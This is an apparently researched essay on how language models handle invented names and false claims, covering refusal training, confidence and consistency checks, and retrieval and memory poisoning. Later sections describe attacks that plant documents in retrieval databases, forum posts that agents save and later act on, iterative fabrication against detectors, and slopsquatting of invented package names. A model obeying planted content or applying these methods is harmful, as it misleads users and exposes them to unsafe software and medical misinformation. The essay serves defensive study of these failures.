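Refusal training works best when a model has learned almost nothing about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided a model's errors by how much they depended on the subject's name. A model's answer that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland depends little on her name, because the model has learned so little about her that it could have given almost any city. The wrong answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago depends more on the name, because it draws on a real association: Obama lived there.

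Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt. They called an error associated if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 16% were associated, and these were mostly about well-known subjects.

They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. So when the model knew something about a subject, it was no more likely to refuse when it was wrong than when it was right. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate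 for those errors only to 33%.

This is a problem for defending against false claims about real things, such as the 1887 Copenhagen Accords. The implications for invented names are less clear. A meaningless name probably resembles Brenda Johnston, but a name made of familiar parts might trigger its own associations.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and varied how often a surname determined a fact about its owner, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. They trained small models on some of these people, and trained them to say "I don't know" about others whose names came from the same pool. As the link between surnames and facts grew stronger, the models refused fewer questions about people they had never encountered and recalled less about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion weights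 did no better than models a tenth of that size.

This is probably because a model doesn't have to learn about a person whose surname predicts the answer. A model could similarly learn that festivals with "Melbourne" in their names are in Melbourne, and then confidently give that location for a festival that doesn't exist.

Another approach is to stop teaching models to state things they don't know. When developers turn a base model into an assistant, they train it on sample answers, some of which contain facts the model never learned. The model may then learn to answer whether or not it knows the facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed such facts from 3,468 sample answers. For each claim, they wrote five questions and had the base model answer each one twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions drew a confirming answer and no more than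 two drew a contradicting one. If too little of a sample answer was left, they replaced it with a refusal.

They compared the resulting version of Qwen3 4B with one trained on the original answers, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses, and precision, the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Because the two groups are the same size, these give the rate of mistaken refusals:

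mistaken refusals = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For invented concepts, recall was 66.3% and precision 71.4%, so the formula gives 0.663 × 0.286 / 0.714, or about 27%. The table shows the results for all three kinds of question.

| Unanswerable questions | Refused: original training | Refused: new training | Answerable ones refused: original | Answerable ones refused: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
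| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented words put into real questions | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

After the new training, the model caught many more fabrications, but its mistaken refusals roughly doubled. Someone who saw only the second and third columns would greatly overestimate the improvement.

A further experiment by Becker and colleagues supports the explanation. They made three training sets with the same 302 refusals but different facts in the other answers. When the model had already learned all of those facts, it refused to write 214 of 500 biographies after training. It refused 13 when it had learned half of them and 4 when it had learned none. The sample refusals had little effect when the other answers trained the model to state facts it had not learned. The answers in the first set also contained somewhat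 more claims, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

Refusal can also depend on the wording of a prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction in the test prompts, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognize when it lacked an answer.

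### Separate answers from memory and from context

When a model refuses to answer, it discards what a retrieved page says, even though the page is often correct. It could instead give two answers, one from its training and one from the page, so that the user can compare them. For the Melbourne festival, it might answer "I don't know" from its training and "2009" from the page.

The earlier model from Minder and colleagues' 2024 work did part of this. It learned to follow either the context or its training on instruction, but it gave one answer at a time, and the researchers chose the source. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* goes further by putting retrieved text into the training prompts. The model is trained to answer correctly if it and the retrieved text can together supply the answer, and to refuse if they can't. This teaches the model when to answer,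 but not to say where the answer came from.

*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) defines the three answers that such training would need: the model's answer without the context, its answer from the context alone, and its final answer combining the two. But the paper uses them to analyse how models write explanations, not to train models.

A model trained to give both the page's answer and its own could still copy the page's answer into the space for its own. To prevent this, the training examples would have to include many pages that answer questions the model can't, with "I don't know" as the correct answer from memory. The skill might also not carry over to other subjects. Shih and colleagues found a signal for how much a model relies on its context, but it transferred poorly even between questions about colours and questions about materials,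 so training on questions about festivals might not help with questions about drugs.

### A training set aimed at false familiarity

These results suggest a training set that nobody seems to have built. It would combine four kinds of name with three kinds of context, and label each example with the right answer and its source. The table outlines the target replies to a question about when a film came out or a festival began. For an invented name, a "true context" is an accurate page about the most similar real things.

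| Name | No context | True context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known: *12 Angry Men* | 1957, from training | 1957, from training and the page | 1957, from training; the page disagrees |
| Real but obscure | I don't know | The page's date, from the page | The page's date, from the page |
| Near miss: *20 Angry Men* | Do you mean *12 Angry Men*? | Do you mean *12 Angry Men*, as on the page? | The page's date, from the page; the title resembles *12 Angry Men* |
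| Recombined: Melbourne Screams | I have no information about it | The page doesn't mention it | The page's date, from the page |

Three of the replies are identical because a true page about an obscure festival, a false page about the same festival and a false page about an invented one can look alike to a model that learned nothing about either festival. If the labels required the model to accept the first page and reject the others, it would learn to guess. The training can therefore teach a model to attribute a claim to a page, but not to determine whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

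Mason and Anand (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. A system whose response depends only on the question must behave the same way whether or not the study exists. It can't have a 90% chance of answering correctly if the study exists and a 90% chance of abstaining if it doesn't, because those chances would add up to more than 100%. Real models also carry information from training, so the proof applies only where training gave the model no information about the answer. Those are also the cases where obscure and invented names are hardest to tell apart.

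Researchers have tried several parts of the proposal. Jung and Gonen can generate recombined names for any field, and can make new ones in case models learn the old ones in training, but they use the names only for testing. Wang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about unfamiliar people with realistic names, and found that this worked less well when names predicted facts. Others have trained models on retrieved text with refusals as targets. Combining all the types of name and context with labels for the source remains untested.

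Whether a name is obscure depends on the model, so developers would have to test each model before labelling its examples. To check that an invented name is unused, they could adapt the prompt in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which has a model search the web and label each name or fact as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last label matters because a failed search doesn't prove that a small festival is imaginary.

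The false pages could also teach the model falsehoods. Nutter and colleagues found that training on invented documents can make a model more willing to accept unrelated fictional names. Developers could reduce this risk by training only on the reply and not on the page. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models trained with a similar precaution. The models learn to answer a question, ask themselves a checking question, revise the answer, judge whether the two versions agree, and then answer or abstain. When the first answer is false, the training skips it and uses only the checking steps.

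Finally, the test should cover fields that the training set leaves out, and use names invented by other methods. Otherwise, the model could score well by recognising the style of one name generator.

### Asking how confident the model is

The easiest check is to ask a model how confident it is, but its answer can be misleading. Mason and Anand tested four small models, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. At 0.3, if you pair a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence rating about 70% of the time. The models were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

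Reversing the ratings would make answers about private matters and future events look trustworthy, although the models were rightly less confident about them. The result also does not show that stated confidence is inverted in larger models.

Mason and Anand got better results by using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. They measured entropy, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when the probability is spread across many. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without checks, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. When a reviewer checked a tenth of the replies, this rose to 81.7% if they were chosen by entropy and 79.2% if they were chosen by length.

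The method failed on citations because models produced invented references with less hesitation than real ones. A name, a year and a journal are easy to supply when they don't have to match a real publication. An attacker who understood this would make fabrications that invite a standard form of answer. For citations, looking up each reference works better.

Telling a model it may say it is unsure seems to work better than asking it for a number. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in many different wordings. They called an error a confabulation if the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. Confabulations made up 36% of errors when the instructions asked only for an answer, and 4% when they also allowed "I don't know".

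This overstates what one user would see, because an error was reclassified if the model expressed doubt under even one wording. The remaining errors were also harder to catch. Detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations before the change and 50% after it. A question about an invented festival has no right answer, however it is worded, so the model either expresses doubt at some point or confabulates.

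### Comparing repeated answers

Another check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p),

where each p is the share of answers in one group. If a model gives five founding years twice each in ten attempts, every p is 0.2 and H is about 2.3 bits. If it says 2009 all ten times, H is 0. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

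Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers score the same as ten identical right ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in four models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen further answers all meant the same as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The score can fall below chance (0.5) because some correct answers vary more than self-consistent errors, which by definition don't vary.

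As models grew, they made fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often, or slightly more. Strong associations seem to be one cause. Wang and colleagues found that four larger models, including GPT-5, answered more confidently and consistently when the names in the question and the answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia articles. In the two models whose internals the researchers could examine, false answers were also harder to detect when the names appeared together more often. A fabrication that points to one obvious answer should therefore be more dangerous than one that suggests many.

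A model can make the same error consistently even when it has the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found cases where a model gave a wrong answer with high certainty although it reliably gave the right one when asked more directly. General methods for reducing errors did disproportionately badly on these cases. Because consistent answers can be wrong, researchers who train models to check themselves need an outside source of truth. The judging prompt in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) scores whether a revised answer is correct separately from whether it agrees with the first.

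A second model can help catch errors, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a classifier for the first model. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83, even though they trained the classifiers on a different set of questions.

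Those tests used ordinary questions, however. Two models trained on similar web pages may both treat "Short Film Festival" as familiar, and both may have learned about bixonimania from the same blog post. Their errors about fabrications could therefore overlap more than their errors on ordinary questions.

### Asking first whether the thing exists

Most of the models in Jung and Gonen's test were better at rejecting an invented item when asked directly whether it exists. A system could therefore ask "Does the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival exist?" before answering a question about when the festival began.

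The extra question could prevent most of GPT-OSS 20B's errors about places, but it would help Llama 3.1 8B much less, because that model was no better at direct questions. Jung and Gonen asked their questions separately, and nobody has measured how often a model that rejects a name in the first step then accepts it in the second.

*Method-Based Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) tests GPT-4o with two invented programs, SuHongKey and HongHanKey. The model typically identified the program as nonexistent when asked simply how to create a project in SuHongKey, but tended to write full instructions when the request contained more procedural detail. The proposed solution is a stored rule that instructs the model to check whether software exists before explaining how to use it. Two names are too few to show how well this works.

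The example suggests checking the name in a separate prompt that contains only the name, because details from the original request can make it seem familiar. The check should also allow the answer "I don't know", since a model that must answer yes or no will reject real but obscure things.

To catch false claims about real things as well, the system would have to pick out and check every name (such as the 1887 Copenhagen Accords) and every claim in the question, not just its subject. Simpler safeguards such as name masking also have drawbacks.

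### What a detection rate means in practice

A detector can catch most fabrications and still be wrong about most of the questions it flags. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, of which 20 (2%) contain fabrications. A detector that catches 90% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of the other questions will flag 18 questions with fabrications and 49 without, so only 18 of the 67 flagged questions (27%) contain a fabrication.

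Catching every fabrication would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 20 of 69, or 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to about 65%. When fabrications are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. False alarms will probably fall mostly on obscure subjects, where people have the fewest other sources.

If Becker and colleagues' model refused 66.3% of the fabrications and 27% of the genuine questions, it would turn away about 13 fabrications and 260 genuine questions. Ordinary questions are probably easier to recognise than those in their test, so the number of genuine questions refused should be lower in practice. But the calculation is a good reason to make a flag trigger a search or a clarifying question instead of a refusal, since either would delay a genuine user by a few seconds.

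The same detector looks different to an attacker, who needs only one fabrication to get through. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of fooling the model, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about 90% in 22. Reducing the chance per attempt to 1% lowers the ten-attempt figure to just under 10%, but the attacker can get back to about 90% with 230 attempts. A program can generate that many made-up festival names almost instantly.

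Real attempts are not independent. If a detector catches every name built in a certain way, ten variations on one such name may all fail. But an attacker who sees which attempts pass can make more like them. They can also practise on an open model, and reuse a successful fabrication until someone notices it.

A useful test should pair each fabrication with a real item of the same type and similar obscurity, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything unfamiliar. It should also let attackers revise their fabrications after seeing the system's replies, and report how many attempts they needed to fool it at a fixed false-alarm rate.

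## What happens when the fabrication arrives in a retrieved document?

A flag that triggers a web search helps only if the search finds reliable pages. Suppose someone publishes a page claiming that the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival began in 2009. For the page to cause a lasting error, the retrieval system has to select it, and the model has to treat it as better evidence than the other documents in the context and repeat its date. If the system keeps a memory, it also has to save the date without its source.

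Developers can intervene at each step. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts defences by step into controls on where stored text comes from, filters on what the system retrieves, and limits on how much a retrieved passage can affect the answer.

### Getting into the context

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker needs only a few poisoned documents to make a system give a false answer. The researchers chose a false answer for each target question and planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system gave the chosen answer to 97% of the questions.

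The clean texts offered little protection because a retriever picks the few texts that best match the question. The planted texts therefore competed only with clean texts on the same subject. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states this as a necessary condition. If q is the question, D the clean database, P the planted texts and k the number of texts retrieved, the attack can succeed only if

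top_k(q, D ∪ P) contains a text from P.

The text must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, so retrieval alone is not enough.

The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers knew the questions in advance and put their texts straight into the database. On the open web, an attacker also needs a search engine to find the page and rank it highly. That is hard for a question about the Melbourne International Film Festival, which many pages discuss, but much easier for one about Melbourne Screams, which has no genuine pages to compete with.

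Researchers have since developed other attacks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) cites one that uses a single planted document and another that tries to stop a system from answering. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares different system designs under poisoning and discusses a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences. Researchers need such comparisons because a success rate like 97% applies to one combination of database, retriever and model.

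### Choosing between two documents

When documents conflict, which one a model trusts can depend more on their order than on their content. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested 21 models on 500 simulated hospital cases. For each case, they took an excerpt from a clinical guideline and made a copy with one misleading change, such as a deleted drug warning. They showed the models both versions in random order and asked which was more trustworthy.

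The models chose the altered guideline over the genuine one in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, where guessing would give 50%. They chose whichever version came first 72.7% of the time. They chose the genuine guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first but only 36.7% when it came second.

In a rough comparison, order mattered more than content. Moving the genuine guideline from second place to first raised its share by 45.6 percentage points. The version in first place won 82.3% of the time if it was genuine and 63.3% if it was altered, a difference of 19 points. Attackers write poisoned documents to match a question closely, so a system that lists the best match first would give those documents the better position.

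The kind of change also mattered.

| Change to the guideline | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong group of patients | 49.9% |
| False endorsement added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Instruction to the model added | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
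| Marked as an outdated version | 11.9% |

The rates in the table are approximate because the published counts behind them add up to 12,002 decisions, but the models made only 10,500. The difference between the top and bottom rows is probably too large for this discrepancy to explain.

Deletions are hard to detect because every sentence that remains can be true. A system that checks each statement against other sources would find nothing wrong with a guideline that no longer mentions a dangerous interaction. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the models described the two versions as equivalent, so they often seem to have missed the change.

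The models had to choose one version and could not report that the two disagreed, so the 40.6% figure doesn't measure how often a hospital system would give harmful advice. Three models that reason before answering averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the others. But stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for nearly all the models.

One possible safeguard is to ask the model twice, reversing the order of the two versions, and accept its choice only if it picks the same version both times. If the two choices were independent, the model would pick the genuine version both times in 0.823 × 0.367, or about 30%, of cases, and the altered version both times in about 11%. The system would settle 41% of cases and be right in 73% of those. The choices are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that many cases would still need another check.

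### When a model follows a document against its training

Studies of how models respond when a document conflicts with their training have produced contradictory results. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) that researchers had been comparing different situations, or regimes.

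In the first regime, the model receives a document and a question but no prompt to state what it already knows. Jeripity Venkata argues that document quality matters most here. Longpre's team swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while Xie's team used fluent new text. This explanation is plausible, but his own experiment did not vary document quality.

In the second regime, the model's own answer is also in the context, and how well the model learned the fact matters most. In the third regime, the instructions tell the model which source to use.

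To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and grouped them by how often people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. He paired each question with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In the second regime, he first put the model's earlier answer into the conversation as the model's own reply, then presented the false sentence as a new source. The table shows how often five models followed the false sentence.

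| Model | Document alone, famous subjects | Own answer first, obscure subjects | Own answer first, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 41% |

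The last column shows rates across all 100 questions in a separate test. Jeripity Venkata's headline figures for this test are higher, at 6% to 71%, apparently because they leave out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the one expected from training. About half of Gemini's replies gave neither answer, so the instruction was better at preventing the false answer than at producing the expected one. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in the second regime also gave neither, which lowers its rates in the middle columns.

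The first column is most relevant to retrieval because an ordinary retrieval prompt supplies text and a question without asking for the model's own answer. In that situation, four of the five models followed nearly every falsehood, even on subjects they had probably learned a lot about.

Putting the model's own answer first helped most with famous subjects. In the second regime, the odds of following the document fell with popularity according to

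odds = constant × (page views + 1)^β,

where β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, if the logarithm in the published model is the natural one. For Llama, β was −0.445, so ten times as many page views multiplied the odds by about 0.36. If the model followed 85% of false sentences about one subject, the formula predicts about 67% for a subject ten times as popular. The effect was weakest for Gemini, which hardly changed between obscure and famous subjects.

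GPT-5.5 followed 98.2% of the false sentences when the prompt stated what it had answered before, but 84.0% when the same answer appeared as a separate turn in the conversation. A developer who wants a model to weigh what it learned in training against a document may therefore need to have it answer first in a separate turn.

All the documents in the experiment were false, so a model that ignored every document would have looked ideal, even though real documents often correct mistakes or supply newer facts. Without a document, the models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they abandoned were already wrong. Some of the false sentences were absurd. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator, where a careful attacker would choose a more likely name.

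### When there is nothing to contradict

If a page names the wrong director for a famous film, the model can compare that claim with its own answer. It has nothing to compare with a founding date for an invented festival, because it learned nothing about the festival. The same is true of a false claim about the origin of a real theory if the model never learned that origin.

Asking for the model's own answer before showing it the page would probably help little when the subject is invented. If the model replies "I don't know", it has given no date for the page to contradict, and if it invents a date, it may keep to that date after reading the page. Jeripity Venkata's test did not include invented subjects, since even its most obscure ones had at least 27 Wikipedia page views a month. But Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed about 95% of the false sentences about those least popular subjects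 after giving their own answers, which suggests that they would follow claims about invented subjects even more often.

Instructing a model to use only its own knowledge could stop it from repeating the page's date, but would also stop it from using an accurate page about a small real festival. A safer reply would attribute the date to the page and say that no other source confirms it.

### Bixonimania

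Bixonimania, an invented eye condition, is the best-known case of a planted topic that no earlier document could contradict. Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team published blog posts about it in early 2024, then two preprints in late April and early May. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the case in Nature in April 2026, under the headline *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

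The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial of blue light on "fifty made-up individuals". It defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. It divides participants into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types. Its acknowledgements include two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, and its listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery".

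Anyone who read the whole paper should have noticed that it was fabricated. The abstract is more convincing because it describes a control group, reports statistical results and calls for further research. It includes the odd wavelengths and skin types, but not the paper's statement that the participants are invented. Retrieval systems often split documents into passages, so a model could receive the abstract without that statement.

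Chatbots were repeating the claims within weeks. According to Smithsonian magazine, which drew on Nature's report, in April 2024 Google's Gemini attributed bixonimania to excessive blue light exposure, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers were to questions that described symptoms without naming the condition. But Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots she tested raised it only after a user had ruled out more common explanations, such as allergies, and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

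The invented condition then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. It found that patients with more severe cases spent more time looking at screens, and its discussion of this finding described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of dark circles linked to blue light. Bixonimania seemed to explain a real finding, which may be why nobody questioned it.

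The journal retracted the article in March 2026 after Nature contacted it. The retraction notice mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", as Victor Tangermann of Futurism reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, by the fictitious authors Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

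ChatGPT still gave inconsistent answers about bixonimania two years after the first posts. In March 2026, it told Nature that the condition was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, it was asked again and treated the condition as real, as Tangermann recounts. Different wording, different search results or chance could each explain the change.

It is unclear whether the chatbots got the claim from training or from live search, because nobody tested the two separately. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in training data, but she also mentions that chatbots read the internet in real time. The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from search. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, but Copilot was already describing bixonimania in April 2024, before the second preprint appeared. Later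 answers could have come from either source.

Jung and Gonen found that a model can also describe an invented disease when there are no pages about it. A chatbot that only confirmed that bixonimania exists might therefore have been responding to a plausible name. Gemini's answer is better evidence that the planted text had an effect, because it mentioned blue light, which nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests.

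The experiment is now hard to repeat with the same name because a search for it finds articles about the hoax. A chatbot that answers correctly today may just have found one of those articles.

### False content in an agent's memory

An agent that saves what it reads can repeat a false claim long after the original page has left its context. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that wakes at regular intervals to check sources such as email and news feeds. In the version they tested, from January 2026, these checks ran in the same session as the user's conversation, and the user might never see what OpenClaw had read.

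The researchers built a closed copy of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and planted nine false posts on it. Three posts recommended versions of real software with known security flaws, three promoted fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited invented research papers. Five agents with different personalities, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during their background checks.

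The agents did ordinary work, and the user asked them, with varying firmness, to save what they had learned. The researchers then opened a new session and gave them a related task without mentioning the forum. The table shows how often an agent saved the false content and how often it later acted on it.

| Request to save | Saved | Acted on later | Acted on later, with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
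| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Request to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

None of the requests mentioned the false content, so a user could trigger the problem with a sensible instruction. The agents made none of these mistakes without a saved note, as the zeros in the first row show.

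The high figures depend on directing an agent to the false post. When the researchers hid it among 19 ordinary posts, the strongest request led agents to save it 28.9% of the time and act on it 17.8% of the time, or 11.1% with search. Even so, an agent that reads forums every day would have many chances to encounter false posts.

Agreement from other users made the posts more persuasive. In an earlier test within a single session, a post had a much weaker effect when at least one comment doubted it, even if a forum moderator had written the post. An attacker can create several accounts more easily than become a moderator. Acceptance also varied with the agent's personality. When a moderator had posted the falsehoods and every comment agreed, a "bold" agent accepted 61.1% of them and a "skeptical" one accepted 16.7%.

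An agent's note may keep a recommendation without recording that it came from a stranger's forum post. In a later session, the recommendation looks like something the agent already knew, so the user has less reason to check it. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of a claim's origin "source laundering" and compare it with failures of source monitoring in people.

The study used one model and an early version of the software. A fix proposed in February 2026 removes some background messages from the session's record, but the agent could still read outside content in the same session as the user's conversation. The researchers suggest recording the source of every memory and running background checks separately, though they did not test either change.

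Another proposal is to check each new memory against existing ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tests such a check on ten long conversations, using 50 facts and a corrupted version of each. The correct facts were already in memory, so the corrupted versions had something to contradict, which an invented festival would not. If the false version of a fact arrived first, the check might reject the true version as inconsistent.

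Some false memories involve no planted content. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that apply an accurate memory in the wrong setting, such as American driving experience in Britain. Recording the memory's source would not prevent that kind of mistake.

### Testing the defences

The main defences work much better when genuine documents about the subject exist. Some simple calculations, with invented numbers, show why.

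One defence is to have the model answer from each document separately and then take a vote, so that a persuasive document cannot change how the model reads the others. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages about when the Melbourne International Film Festival began. If six give the right year, three give none and one planted page gives 2009, the right year wins six to one. If five of the ten pages are planted and only three of the others give a year, the false year wins five to three. The defence therefore depends on how many genuine pages answer the question rather than how many pages the system retrieves.

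A single planted page about Melbourne Screams wins by one vote to none. If the system required two votes, the attacker could publish a second page, and the requirement would also make the system reject true answers about small festivals that have only one page.

Filtering is meant to remove planted documents before the model reads them. *PoisonedRAG* tested two early methods, rewording the question and looking for text to which a model assigns low probability, and neither gave enough protection. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* looks for unusual patterns in word frequency, because planted texts tend to share more of their wording than genuine ones. An attacker could weaken that signal by varying the wording, and the survey describes attacks that already aim for natural text.

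Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted documents and an attacker plants five. The chance that at least one gets through is about 41% if the filter judges each one independently, and closer to 10% if the documents are so similar that the filter catches all of them or none. A planted document about a famous festival may be outvoted by several genuine pages, but if the festival is invented, the planted document would be the only evidence.

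Filters also remove genuine documents. If a filter rejects 5% of them, it will remove at least one of ten genuine pages about 40% of the time. This matters little if the remaining pages agree. But if a real festival has only one page, there is a 5% chance that the filter will remove the only evidence for it.

As the title of *Ranking Is Not Deciding* suggests, a filter with a good AUROC can still lack a workable cut-off. For example, if a developer sets the cut-off using encyclopedia articles, the filter could reject too many genuine forum posts, because forum posts may all score as more suspicious.

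Provenance labels, which record where each document came from, affect models more than one might expect. In the guideline test, models chose a version marked as outdated only 11.9% of the time but chose versions with invented citations 39.3% of the time, so a label's content cannot be trusted without verification. The experiment by Shih and colleagues also showed that models follow more false claims when the prompt presents them as authoritative. A label is therefore useful only if the system bases it on something the attacker cannot control, rather than on a page's own claim to be official.

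Even an honest label does not establish that a claim is true, though it helps the user decide whether to look further.

Independent corroboration offers the strongest protection, if the sources really are independent. Suppose five sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. The chance that a majority is wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

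or less than 1%. If four of the sources copied the fifth, the chance is still 10%.

Bixonimania shows how easily a system could miscount independent sources. By the end of 2024, two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article had mentioned the condition, but all five trace back to one team. A system that followed the article's reference would have found a fake preprint and no independent evidence. But many web pages repeat claims without citing their sources, which leaves a system no reference to follow.

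A system could combine several of these defences by first asking the model for its own answer, then reading the documents separately, counting independent sources and reporting any disagreement. This should work well for a false claim about a famous film. For an obscure subject covered by only one page, the most useful result may be an answer that identifies the page as its only support.

### When a search stops helping

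A search is good at exposing an invented name if nobody has published anything under it. The experiment on agent memory offers some support for this. With the strongest request to save, agents later recommended the fictional financial services in 73.3% of runs without search and 20.0% with it. For unsafe versions of real software, which have many genuine pages, search lowered the rate only from 80.0% to 60.0%.

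But each of those percentages covers only about 15 runs, and search reduced mistakes about invented research papers less, from 73.3% to 46.7%. When the false post was still in the session, making search available did not reduce mistakes about the financial services. To benefit from search, an agent has to run it and treat a lack of results as a warning.

An attacker can remove that warning by publishing a page. This can happen with software packages even when the model invents the package's name. Programmers often build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. Coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. If the programmer tries to install it, the installation fails and reveals the mistake.

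An attacker who notices the name the model invented can register it and upload harmful code, so the next installation succeeds. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after "slop", a slang term for poor AI output. It differs from the bixonimania case, in which people invented the name and chatbots repeated it.

A system that checks whether the package exists would have caught the original mistake, but it would approve the attacker's version. The attack is most worthwhile when a model keeps inventing the same name. If an assistant recommends the same invented package in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a million replies will send about 100 people to it. Self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy is bad at detecting, are therefore the most useful to an attacker.

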